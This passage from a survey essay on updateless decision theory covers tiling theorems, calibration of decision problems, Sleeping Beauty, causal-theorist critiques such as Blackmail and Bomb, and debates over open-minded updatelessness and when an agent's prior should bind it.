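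The theorem for UDT1.1 needs only one further assumption, that the world is fair, in the sense that a policy's expected utility depends only on the outward behaviour it produces. The two policies are then worth the same, so UDT1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves rewriting itself. Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because UDT1.1 fixes all its responses in a single calculation and so never has to trust a later decision. Any realistic agent will have to think afresh in new situations, and its earlier self can't know exactly what it will conclude.

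They therefore turned to UDT1, which chooses one response at a time. Their first theorem about it assumes that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers it singly. This removes the coordination failures that led Dai to UDT1.1. But it comes close to assuming the conclusion, and they describe it as a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good. Their third theorem replaces it with a more detailed set:

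- A self-modifying action changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and can't force a further self-modification.
- Taking that action is worth exactly as much as pretending to take it while already having the response it would have forced.
- If the agent knows only that its response to one observation will come from the best pair of responses to two observations, it expects to do at least as well as if it knew which response that was.
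- The agent is certain that its best response to one observation, considered alone, is also part of the best pair.
- The agent is certain that whatever it does will be the output of UDT1, though it need not know what that output is.

Under these assumptions, UDT1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. This is closer to real trust, because the agent relies on its later decisions without knowing what they will be.

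The third assumption is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They also call the limits on self-modification "obviously severe", and the proof requires the agent to have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs, which is hard to arrange without contradiction. Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorems show only that the agent, judging by its own prior, sees no gain in changing itself. An agent with a foolish prior would therefore preserve its way of choosing just as faithfully as an agent with a wise one. The theorems also do not show that only updateless agents tile.

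Demski (2026), in *Understanding Trust: Project Update*, describes a follow-up paper as an incremental improvement. The new paper drops the special class of self-modifying actions whose effects are known and certain, and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. According to his mentor profile at MATS, an AI safety research training programme (*Abram Demski*), he now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory and is modelling trust between updateful reasoners instead.

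### Putting the agent into the problem

In 2026 Demski also defended UDT without appealing to self-modification. He distinguishes two ways of thinking about a decision theory. The first is as advice for somebody who already has certain beliefs and options, and the best advice for somebody looking at two full boxes is to take both. The second is as a design, which we judge by putting it into a situation and seeing what happens.

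On the second view, a decision problem is something like a program. It takes a decision procedure as input, queries it with one or more sets of beliefs and options, and returns a history of what happened and its utility. The program can't read the procedure's code, but it can query the procedure about a situation that never occurs, as a predictor does.

This lets us check whether an agent's beliefs fit the problem it is in. One example is the gene that causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Followers of CDT smoke whether or not they have the gene. So if everyone in the problem follows CDT, smoking is not evidence of the gene, and an agent who believes it is has a false belief about itself. Demski says such a problem isn't "calibrated" for that agent and thinks it would be unfair to judge the agent by its performance there.

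He considers two definitions of calibration. Under observation calibration, the agent's beliefs must match the statistics of the worlds in which its observation is true. Under subjective-state calibration, they must match the statistics of every occasion when the problem puts the agent in the same state of mind, including any that exist only in a predictor's reasoning.

Observation calibration and subjective-state calibration differ in transparent Newcomb. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent would take both boxes on seeing the million. To make its forecast, the predictor has to consult the agent's procedure as if the second box were full. It learns that the agent would take both, so it leaves the box empty. The procedure's belief that the box is full satisfies observation calibration, which tests that belief only against worlds where the agent really sees a full box, but it violates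 subjective-state calibration, because the procedure received the belief when there was no full box. To restore subjective-state calibration, we have to let the agent believe only that the box *appears* full, and that this may be happening inside the predictor's reasoning.

An agent with those more cautious beliefs doesn't need UDT. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that the predictor is only imagining it, and it cares how much the real agent gets. Then leaving the $1,000 has an even chance of causing the predictor to put in the million, so even a follower of CDT would leave it. Subjective-state calibration therefore favours updateful theories, because it admits only problems in which the agent's present beliefs are enough for it to choose well. Observation calibration admits a wider class, including problems in which a predictor asks what the agent would do after seeing something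 that never happens. If we score procedures by their average utility across this wider class, UDT does best. It takes one box in transparent Newcomb and pays in counterfactual mugging.

Demski leans towards observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems, but he says he could come to think that the two definitions are equally general. He acknowledges the drawback that UDT gives the best procedure for each observation-calibrated problem but no single procedure that is best for all of them, because the agent isn't told which prior to use. CDT and EDT, by contrast, need only the agent's present beliefs and options (and, for CDT, information about causes). Demski also concedes that real agents are often badly wrong about their circumstances, and that learning doesn't always correct this.

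This argument depends heavily on its scoring rule, which is average utility over the whole problem. One-boxers come out ahead by that measure in the original Newcomb's problem, but two-boxers have always rejected it as a test of whether the choice was rational. They can reject it here for the same reason, or reply that policies and acts have different standards. To the second reply, Demski answers that a single agent's decisions should serve a shared purpose, so good advice shouldn't set them against one another. This idea is appealing, but an agent that cares only about what happens in the world it actually finds itself in can reasonably doubt that it shares a purpose with the versions of itself that a predictor imagines.

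### Sleeping Beauty's coupon

Choosing a policy also helps with anthropic problems, in which an agent has to reason about where or when it exists, or which copy it is. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. She can't tell the wakings apart. "Halfers" think that on waking she should give heads a probability of one half, because she always knew that she would wake. "Thirders" say one third, because two of the three possible wakings follow tails.

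Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, sets this argument aside and looks for the right decision directly. Each time Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin fell tails. Suppose that all her winnings go to a cause that she supports at every waking. On Sunday, she can work out the value of a policy of buying at price *x*. After tails she will buy twice and gain 1 − *x* each time, and after heads she will buy once and lose *x*, so the policy is worth

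1/2 × 2(1 − *x*) + 1/2 × (−*x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2

Beauty should therefore buy at any price below £2/3, or about 67p. The calculation uses only the coin's probability of one half, so she doesn't need to know how likely it is that today is Monday, or whether the halfers are right.

A thirder who ignores her other waking also pays up to 67p, since she gives tails a probability of two thirds. But if she treats her choice now as a sure sign of her choice at the other waking, as a follower of EDT might, she values buying at 2/3 × 2(1 − *x*) − 1/3 × *x*, which is positive for any price below 80p. She has counted the second waking twice, once in her probabilities and once in her payoffs. If the coupon costs 75p, she will buy it and lose an average of 12.5p per experiment, a loss she could have foreseen on Sunday.

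The price depends on what Beauty cares about. If she wants to maximise the average welfare of her waking selves instead of the total, a policy of buying is worth 1/2 × (1 − *x*) + 1/2 × (−*x*), so she should pay no more than 50p. Selfish copies can reach either figure, depending on which possible versions of themselves they count as "me". Beauty can choose a policy without working out which waking this is, but Armstrong concludes that the decision problem is incomplete until we say how much the copies value one another.

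The Sunday calculation also relies on dynamic consistency, so it isn't entirely independent support for UDT. Armstrong assumes that an agent can commit itself to a future decision unless its later self has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences. In versions where the experimenters create the copies from nothing, no Sunday self exists to make a commitment, so he adds the principle that how a problem came about shouldn't affect the choice. For selfish copies he needs another principle, which treats the copies' decisions as linked, and he accepts that a causal theorist could object to it.

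He then extends the approach to agents that aren't identical. He calls this extension anthropic decision theory and describes it as the anthropic version of UDT. The agents look for a "self-confirming linking", a claim about their joint decisions that comes true if they all believe it. For instance, if two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma both believe that they will make the same choice, both will cooperate, which makes the belief true. The belief that they will choose differently isn't self-confirming, because it would lead both to defect. An agent that follows the theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds. Armstrong claims only that agents who adopt the theory can secure certain gains, not that it is the ideal decision theory. Agents with different interests must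 also agree on how to divide those gains, and he assumes that they have a way to do so.

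## The case against, from causal and evidential decision theorists

A causal decision theorist can accept almost every calculation in favour of updateless decision theory and still reject the theory. She agrees that agents who follow the policy that is best according to their prior end up better off on average, and she would pay to become one of them. But she doesn't think this makes their acts rational, because a disposition can be worth having even if some of the acts it leads to are mistakes.

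The best-known statements of this objection are about functional decision theory (FDT). Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) explains why he found the theory unconvincing after refereeing a paper on it, and MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) argues that the theory has fatal problems in its current form. FDT and UDT both judge a choice by the probabilities the agent held before it observed anything, so objections to that feature count against both.

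### Blackmail and procreation

Schwarz imagines a man who has done something that would ruin him if it became public. A blackmailer offers to keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and seldom bothers anyone who won't. The man is certain he will never face a similar situation again, so refusing now can't deter anyone later. Schwarz thinks the man would be insane not to pay. Under FDT, he should refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave people who refuse alone. Schwarz answers that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table", since the man has already been blackmailed.

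UDT also recommends refusing if the blackmailer is accurate enough. Suppose that he threatens everyone who would pay, and threatens people who would refuse with probability *e*. By the prior, a policy of paying costs $1 and a policy of refusing costs *e* times the cost of ruin. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, refusing is better only when *e* is below one in a million. So the tiny demand that makes refusing look so foolish also means that UDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer is extremely accurate. But Schwarz can stipulate a blackmailer that accurate, and then the objection applies to both theories.

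His other case is about a man deciding whether to have children. The man is sure that children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He also has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, his father might well have done so, and the man would not exist. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, which makes him miserable. A follower of CDT would notice that he already exists, stay childless and have a much better life.

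This is Parfit's hitchhiker with birth in place of rescue. The hitchhiker, however, was alive before the driver decided, and could have wanted then to be someone who pays. Nobody can prefer one policy to another before he is born. Whether FDT's followers do worse here depends on whether we count people who are never born. Among people who exist, followers of CDT are happier, but fewer people are born into families that follow CDT. UDT has the same difficulty whenever the father's decision depends on the son's algorithm, because its prior includes worlds in which the son was never born.

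Schwarz also thinks that a CDT agent with different desires can get most of the advantages of refusing blackmail. A man proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse by CDT's own standard, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. Different desires also help in a Prisoner's Dilemma between clones. In Schwarz's version, both get one year in prison if neither confesses and five years if both do, while a lone confessor goes free and the other gets ten. If each clone cares as much about the other's sentence as about her own, staying silent is never worse than confessing. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a causal decision theorist that cares about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems practically never arise.

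This plausibly explains why people have pride and loyalty. It is less useful to someone who wants an agent to pursue a fixed goal, because the advice is to give the agent a different goal.

### Bomb

MacAskill's main objection relies on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain what each of its options will bring should choose the one with the best result. In his example, the last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty, but she has to pay $100 to take it. The left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to predict her choice. It put the bomb in the left-hand box if it predicted that she would take the right-hand one, and left the left-hand box empty if it predicted that she would take that one. The predictor makes a mistake once in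 a trillion trillion cases, and it left a note saying that it predicted she would take the right-hand box.

UDT's answer depends on whether the simulated woman saw a bomb, which the story doesn't specify, as Dai pointed out in the discussion of MacAskill's post. If she didn't, the best policy is to take the left box when it is empty and the right box when it isn't, so UDT agrees with everyone else. The disagreement arises only if she did. In that case, let *D* be the amount of money that would be as bad to lose as dying in this way, and assume that she takes the left box whenever it is empty.

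| Her choice on seeing the bomb | If the forecast is right | If the forecast is wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | No bomb, pays nothing | Burns to death | *D* ÷ 10^24 |
| Right | Bomb, pays $100 | No bomb, pays nothing | Just under $100 |

A policy of taking the left box is therefore better unless *D* exceeds about $10^26, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output. If she values her life at $10 million, the policy's risk of death has an expected cost of $10^-17. People take far bigger risks of death to save much less than $100.

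But she can see the bomb, and she can pay $100 to walk away and live happily. She has no reputation to protect and will never meet another predictor. The policy's advantage comes from cases where the box is empty, and she knows that hers isn't one of them.

One LessWrong reader objected that Bomb relies on people's trouble with tiny probabilities. Most people wouldn't press a button that paid $100 and carried the same minute risk of burning to death, even though no predictor is involved. The reader suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making errors more common. If the predictor is wrong 1 per cent of the time, a policy of taking the left box costs $10 on average and a policy of taking the right box costs $99. Someone who sees the fine and takes the left box anyway loses an extra $900, which seems odd but not insane. The horror of the example therefore explains some of its force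 but not the disagreement, because losing the $900 also violates Guaranteed Payoffs.

Demski compares the woman who complains about the bomb to a gambler who has lost a bet at a trillion trillion to one and now says it was a bad bet. I don't think the comparison works as it stands, because the gambler has already lost, while the woman can still take the other box. An employee of MIRI gave a better comparison in the same discussion. A good predictor offers a bet on a fair coin, in which the agent wins $2 or loses $1 and can refuse to pay after losing. The predictor pays out only if it expects that the agent would have paid after a loss. A policy of paying is worth 50 cents on average, and the loser, like the woman, still has a choice. However, this is counterfactual mugging with smaller sums, so anyone who would refuse to pay the $100 in that problem will also refuse to pay the $1.

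Other defenders argue that the woman can't rule out being the simulation, and is almost certain to be it. But she is almost certain to be it only if she is someone who would take the left box, because the simulation always sees a bomb and the real version of such a person almost never does. If she is someone who would take the right box, both versions see a bomb and the chance that she is the simulation is about one half. Taking the left box would then give her an even chance of saving the real woman $100 and an even chance of burning to death. The argument therefore gives a reason to take the left box only to people who already accept the updateless answer.

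Dai accepts that a version of the objection works when we apply UDT to humans. A woman who cares about herself could reason that if she is a simulation, her choice doesn't matter to her, because the simulation is about to end, and if she is real, the left box will kill her. She could conclude that she should take the right box. Preferences like hers, which depend on which person or copy one is, are called indexical values. UDT can't represent them, because its utility function ranges over histories of the world and has no marker for "me". Another reader answered that she would have wanted to bind herself in advance to taking the left box. Dai said she could point out that she hadn't done so, and he was not sure how to reply. He thinks this is a problem for UDT as a theory of human choice, but not for designing an AI, which doesn't need selfish values.

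A later defence, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), argues that the critics miss that the agent and predictor depend on the same decision procedure. But MacAskill's example already includes a simulation of the agent. He accepts the connection but denies that it gives someone who can see the bomb a reason to choose to burn.

Some of MacAskill's other objections are weaker against UDT. He suggests that an agent who once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since learned that it prefers hummus, would have to choose avocado because that was best by its prior. Demski replies that a policy can be "choose whichever I turn out to like", which is better by the prior than always choosing avocado. MacAskill also objects that FDT treats a predictor very differently from a statistical regularity, although a series of tiny changes could turn one into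 the other. UDT can treat dependence as a matter of degree. In Newcomb's problem, it takes one box if doing so raises the probability of the million by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Its advice still flips at that threshold, but so does any choice between two options when one becomes slightly better than the other.

### Why aren't two-boxers rich?

One-boxers have been asking two-boxers since the 1970s, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Followers of EDT often use this argument, but it counts against them in transparent Newcomb, where they take both boxes. Only updateless agents can use it in both the standard and transparent versions of the problem.

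Schwarz replies that which agent does better depends on what we compare. If two agents are both looking at a million dollars and a thousand dollars, the one who takes everything leaves with $1,000 more. Updateless agents do better only when we also count how often each kind of agent gets to see the million. He agrees that an engineer choosing a decision rule for a machine should count this. But the engineer's choice would then depend on the environment. If somebody punished followers of FDT by offering them only bad options, the engineer would be wise to choose a different rule.

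Yudkowsky and Soares tried to exclude such cases by claiming success only on "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem. A causal decision theorist can say that this excludes Newcomb's problem too, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. Schwarz could find no independent definition of fairness under which FDT always scores best on fair problems. Demski concedes that the paper "dropped the ball" here. He proposes using single-player games, drawn as trees of choices and chance events, in which the best strategy is the one with the highest expected value from the start. In these games there is no way to punish an agent for its theory. But representing Bomb this way requires treating the predictor's simulation as another point at which the player herself moves, which a causal theorist needn't accept.

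Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that everyone, whatever decision theory they accept, would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill answers that this depends on what her parents know. If he knew what was in the opaque box and she didn't, he would hope that she followed CDT, because she would get an extra $1,000. If FDT's followers were being burned at the stake, he would want her to follow almost any other theory.

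Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, tests the argument from wealth by asking how a predictor could work in practice. One realistic method is to sort people into categories, such as philosophy students, and look up what others in each category have done. Neal simplifies this by having the predictor make the same forecast for everyone. If most people take one box, everyone's opaque box contains the million, and otherwise they are all empty. Each participant knows that 80 per cent of people make the same choice, but not which choice it is.

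Someone who considers herself typical, and who starts out thinking that either majority is equally likely, should treat her own choice as evidence. If she takes one box, the probability that most people do the same is

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

EDT therefore assigns an expected value of $800,000 to taking one box and $201,000 to taking both. Yet in any given population, either everyone finds the million or nobody does, so each two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than each one-boxer.

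A one-boxer can answer by comparing populations. If half the populations have a one-boxing majority, one-boxers are richer on average because most of them live in the lucky populations. Neal discusses a similar comparison for the Prisoner's Dilemma and replies that people don't control which group they belong to. I think this reply is right for predictors that rely on categories, and it weakens the inference from being richer on average to having chosen better.

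The argument from wealth also causes trouble for FDT. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. This predictor isn't running anything like the agent's algorithm, so FDT presumably takes both boxes. Its English followers would find the opaque box empty and leave with $1,000, while Scots who take one box would leave with $1 million. Several defenders accept this, arguing that taking one box is pointless if the forecast depends only on nationality. That seems sensible, but it means they too reject the argument from wealth when the predictor isn't running something like the agent's algorithm. UDT's answer depends on how its mathematical intuition treats the connection between the agent's choice and the forecast.

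Neal's other conclusion leaves fewer cases where updateless theories are needed. He argues that near-perfect prediction of a person would require simulating her thoughts in detail. If consciousness depends only on how a system functions, the simulation would be conscious and couldn't tell that it wasn't the real participant. CDT would then also recommend taking one box, as it does for Demski's agent that may exist only in the predictor's reasoning. This works only if the simulated participant cares how much money the real one gets, an assumption Dai questioned in Bomb. Neal also allows that there may be intermediate cases, where a prediction is too accurate to be based on categories but involves no conscious simulation. An example would be a predictor that proved from a program's source code what the program would do.

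### Acts, policies and promises to oneself

MacAskill suggests a compromise he calls global causal decision theory, which evaluates acts, characters and decision procedures each by their own effects. In chess, the player who delivers checkmate wins, but a good player follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, confessing can be the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma even though it is better to be the sort of person who stays silent. MacAskill adds that the best procedure for an agent to run won't be CDT, EDT or FDT, because no brain could do their calculations at every moment. It will be a collection of shortcuts instead.

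This means accepting that an agent's best acts may not form its best plan. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, gives an example where they don't. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. After choosing, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

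| Plan | One box predicted | Two boxes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

A follower of CDT trusts the predictor, so she bets that the prediction was right. But whichever boxes she took, she would have made $50 more by choosing the other option and making the opposite bet, whatever the prediction was. Two-boxers object that one-boxers knowingly pass up $1,000, and Ahmed can likewise object that followers of CDT knowingly pass up $50.

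In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz replies that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its later acts like somebody else's. Nobody thinks that two people in a Prisoner's Dilemma are each irrational because they could have done better together. If he is right, the fact that followers of CDT would pay to bind themselves does not count against the theory, because people often have reason to restrain others.

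Demski rejects both compromises. He thinks the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should take the best acts, so a theory that gives conflicting answers at different levels contains a mistake. This follows from his view that one agent's decisions should serve a shared purpose. Schwarz denies that view when he compares a future self to another person.

Causal theorists have a good reply to the claim about levels. Suppose someone offers you a large sum to believe that the Earth is flat. You would profit from acquiring the belief, but it would still be false. Similarly, an agent can benefit from acquiring a disposition whose acts are irrational. An updateless theorist can answer that beliefs can be judged by whether they are true, whereas acts can be judged only by how well they serve the agent's ends. The two sides would still disagree about whether to judge this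 by the agent's present situation or by all the situations it might have been in, which was the original dispute.

One can also keep the updateless verdicts without calling the acts rational in the ordinary sense. Everyone agrees that it would be useful to bind oneself before meeting a predictor. People can do this to some extent by resolving to, as when someone gets up early because she decided to the night before. An agent could therefore make a general resolution to do whatever it would have been best to bind herself to. On this commitment reading, she is keeping her resolution when she pays the driver or refuses the blackmailer, and nobody has to claim that she can change the past. Taking the left box in Bomb becomes something like dying to keep a promise, which is terrible but intelligible.

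However, a resolution gives the agent causal reasons to act only if somebody predicts it. It can't influence a predictor who made the forecast before she resolved anything, as the dead predictor in Bomb may have done, whereas UDT's advice doesn't depend on when she first heard of UDT. And if she can break the resolution when she sees the bomb, a causal theorist will tell her to. The commitment reading therefore needs the further assumption that loyalty to one's past self matters in its own right. Some people may feel that it does, but an agent that cares only about money needn't share that value.

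### How philosophers have received the theory

MacAskill wrote his critique because many people on LessWrong took FDT very seriously while academic decision theorists mostly ignored it. The philosopher Hilary Greaves gave one reason for this neglect in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. She said that nobody had set out functional, timeless and updateless decision theory with the precision and rigour that philosophers expect of CDT and EDT, so she couldn't tell whether there was a real competitor or only intriguing ideas that might lead to one. This is a little harsh on UDT1.1, whose rule can be stated in one line, but fair about the mathematical intuition that the rule relies on. Dai has since said that he and others haven't found a rigorous version without serious open problems, and that he regards UDT as a promising direction more than as a good theory.

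In his referee report, Schwarz recommended that Yudkowsky and Soares revise their paper heavily and resubmit it, but they had already revised it once and the editors rejected it. He complained that they had no account of how to suppose a mathematical falsehood, that their criticisms of CDT and EDT were often superficial or mistaken, and that they didn't mention similar proposals by David Gauthier and Justin Fisher. He denied that the paper had failed because Yudkowsky and Soares were outsiders, and thought it could probably have been published after more work.

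FDT reached a leading journal soon afterwards, when *The Journal of Philosophy* published *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020). The paper presented new counterexamples to CDT and EDT and offered FDT as the solution to both sets. But the hostility continued. According to *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), virtually all analytic philosophers sympathetic to the LessWrong community complain that its members make philosophical errors, especially in decision theory.

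Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, applies methods from medical and social statistics to these problems. He complains that decision theorists on all sides, including Levinstein and Soares, say that one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes imagining that a theory is imposed on a whole population and measuring how well its members would then do. That would make the claims precise, but a causal theorist who separates rational acts from useful dispositions could accept the resulting ranking and deny that it shows which acts are rational.

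An experiment is unlikely to settle the dispute, because both sides would expect an updateless program to win more money against a predictor that could read its code. Schwarz prefers to judge a theory by how well its followers do across a wide range of situations, however they came to be in them. He thinks that selfish followers of CDT generally do better by this test than selfish followers of FDT, but he admits that he can't prove his test is the better one. It would help to have an argument, from premises that both sides accept, about whether an agent's choice now has to fit the plan it would have made earlier. Without one, people have to decide whether it is harder to believe that it can be rational to burn to death for the sake of $100 or that the correct theory of rational choice is one its followers would pay to stop following.

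## Whether old beliefs should bind an agent that has learned more

Someone who accepts the updateless answer to every puzzle so far still has to say which prior the agent should use and whether it may ever revise that prior. Supporters of UDT disagree about this. The LessWrong encyclopedia entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2026) says that UDT works well on clearly defined problems to which the prior assigns a high probability, but that in some senses it does not learn.

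This difficulty is easy to miss in the usual examples because they supply the prior. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) asks how a real agent would come to have such a convenient prior. A real agent would more plausibly start with very broad beliefs, gather evidence for years, and become confident that it was facing Nesov's predictor. Under UDT, it would then pay only if nothing else in its original beliefs outweighed the predictor's offer.

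Demski offers Lizard World as a case that might. Suppose the agent's prior gave it an even chance of living on Earth or in a world of lizards, who richly reward anyone whose policy is to act updatefully everywhere else. With a prize of $10,000 and a payment of $100, a policy of paying the predictor on Earth is worth $4,950 on average. If the lizards offer more than that for refusing, UDT refuses, even if the agent has lived on Earth all its life. If the prior probability of Lizard World is only one in a million, UDT still refuses when the reward exceeds about $4.95 billion.

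One reader replied that any Bayesian can have this problem. An agent might start out convinced that a god who never intervenes will reward it after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. Demski agreed, but he thinks the problem is worse for UDT, because an updateful agent can at least ignore Lizard World once it knows it is on Earth. Another reader suggested that for every world that rewards refusing there may be one that punishes it, and the two would cancel out. Demski conceded that he had overstated how often such worlds would dominate an agent's choices, but he doubts that everything cancels, and nothing in the theory guarantees that it will.

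### What an agent gains and loses by learning

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that no refinement of UDT will remove this difficulty, because it comes from a trade-off between two benefits. An agent that lets its choice depend on a fact can respond to the world as it is, but it loses the ability to coordinate with the versions of itself that would have learned something different. In counterfactual mugging, letting the choice depend on the coin saves $100 after heads and forfeits $10,000 after tails.

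Yudkowsky objected that he didn't recognise updatelessness in this picture of agents who are afraid to learn. He wrote that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it reacts to each piece of news as its past self would have wanted. Soto accepted this and said his talk of frightened agents had been a caricature for lay readers. A UDT agent can learn freely, and can act on what it learns if its policy calls for that. But the prior has to determine which facts the agent will act on before the agent knows how useful those facts are, so the agent's judgment about how to respond to them can't be better than its past self's.

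Soto argues that an agent can't keep the coordination by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned. If the decision didn't depend on what the agent had learned, the agent would simply be updateless.

One can also say that a good prior would allow for its own gaps. In the exchange *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, Soto grants that this helps, but adds that "eventually your prior needs to end". He thinks it would end long before the agent knew enough to commit itself to anything forever. This seems right for any agent of limited size in a complicated world. Soto's point doesn't count against UDT as a theory of an ideal agent that has thought of everything, but nobody is or can build such an agent.

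### A coin made of mathematics

The same trade-off arises for mathematical facts. Suppose the predictor uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the digit been even. To prevent the predictor from choosing a digit that suits it, the agent can name a random position before hearing the rules. Until it calculates the digit, the agent should think odd and even are equally likely, so it would gladly bind itself to paying.

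Now the agent learns that the digit is even. After a coin lands heads, one can still say it might have landed tails, but the digit could never have been odd, because the definition of pi determines it.

In Dai's original algorithm, the weights of heads and tails never change, but the probabilities for the digit come from the agent's mathematical intuition. If that intuition improves as the agent calculates, it will eventually give "odd" a probability of zero, and the agent will keep its money. To make the agent pay, we would have to make it choose by the mathematical beliefs it had before calculating, which is called logical updatelessness.

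The argument from binding supports logical updatelessness as much as the ordinary kind, since in both cases the agent would have wanted to commit itself beforehand. But it is hard to say how far back the agent should go. Soto points out that the same question arises for the hundredth digit of pi, the tenth, and Fermat's Last Theorem. An agent that went back far enough would choose its policy using the beliefs of someone who couldn't do arithmetic. Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in algorithmic information theory, objects that such an agent could follow a stupid strategy forever because it had once been wrong about mathematics.

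One of Soto's readers proposed a compromise: the agent acts on everything it calculates but remains updateless about what it observes. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and it would still do well on the versions of Newcomb's problem it was likely to meet. Soto objected that philosophers since W. V. Quine have doubted that truths of reason can be sharply separated from truths of observation. This is a fairly weak objection to a machine design, because in Dai's formalism observations arrive as the input X and everything else is calculation. Soto also objected that an agent that acts on its calculations may lose out to agents that don't.

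The compromise has another drawback, which its proposer accepts. An agent that expects a mugging over a digit of pi will want some outside means of binding itself. UDT's supporters criticize CDT and EDT for requiring this, so anyone who tolerates it in the compromise needs a reason not to tolerate it in those theories.

### Priors that can grow

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, start from a different weakness of early commitments, which is that an agent may never have thought of some possibility when it made its plan. They call an agent closed-minded if it sticks to its plan when a new possibility occurs to it. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had thought of this possibility then, and switches to whichever policy still open to it is best by that prior.

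Their example is a version of the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Alice's opponent is a predictor, so she plans never to swerve, expecting the predictor to foresee this and swerve instead. She values that outcome at 0, being the only one to swerve at −1, and a crash at −10. The predictor then keeps coming. Alice now considers for the first time that some predictors might be crazy and never swerve, whatever they foresee.

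If *p* is the prior probability that Alice should have given to a crazy predictor, a policy of never swerving is worth −10*p*. A policy of swerving when the predictor keeps coming is worth −1, because a normal predictor would foresee it and keep coming too. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves if *p* is more than one tenth, while a closed-minded Alice drives on whatever *p* is.

This still differs considerably from ordinary updating. If *p* is 5 per cent, the open-minded Alice drives on, since −0.5 is better than −1. An updateful driver would swerve, because the car coming at her is now nearly conclusive evidence that she is about to crash. Open-mindedness protects Alice from possibilities she overlooked, but not from those she considered and thought unlikely.

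It also lets others exploit her. A normal predictor can keep coming because this will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve. Macé and his co-authors consider a variant that revises its plan only when doing so wouldn't expose it to such exploitation, and they show that no agent can always be both unexploitable and optimal by its revised prior. They prefer the exploitable version. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, they admit that this agent loses value to exploiters, but reply that it maximises the right expected value.

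The proposal doesn't specify how the agent should choose its revised prior. Spreading probability evenly over the possibilities would make *p* one half, while thinking about how predictors come to exist might make it very small. Some philosophers hold that a new possibility shouldn't change the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. Macé and colleagues note that this rule doesn't always hold, because discovering a possibility can be evidence about the others.

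### Facing facts eventually

Demski's 2024 defence of open-mindedness goes further, because the agent has thought of Lizard World and given it too much weight. He imagines that the predictor comes back every week, for ever, about the same coin. Each time, it asks for another $100 because the coin landed heads, and it would have paid $10,000 if the coin had landed tails. UDT recommends paying every week, because a trade that was good once is still good when repeated. Demski expects that by the hundredth week many people will feel foolish for giving so much to a world that never existed.

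Not all of his readers did. One was happy to pay for fifty years. With weekly visits, that means giving up $260,000 for what was once an even chance of $26 million. Demski later said that the example persuades only people who already agree with him, and that Lizard World makes the point better.

He offers a condition called Eventual Learning as an example of a possible alternative. At time *t*, the agent follows UDT with the beliefs it held at an earlier time *f*(*t*), which lags behind *t* but grows without limit. Suppose the lag is half the agent's age in weeks, and the agent sees the coin land in week 10. It stops paying in week 20, when the result enters the beliefs it uses to choose. If the predictor tosses a new coin every week, the agent keeps paying, because those beliefs never include the latest toss.

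The obvious objection is that this agent is dynamically inconsistent, since in week 10 it would want to stop its later self from refusing. Demski raises this objection in an imaginary dialogue and answers that it assumes the prior is worth trusting. UDT departs from the best play in the agent's actual situation only when the prior gives it a reason, but he says a "prior reason" isn't the same as a "good reason". An agent can also expect its later beliefs to be better than its current ones without knowing what they will be. Demski doesn't claim that Eventual Learning is a true requirement of rationality, and it is an open problem whether some broad prior would make ordinary UDT satisfy it.

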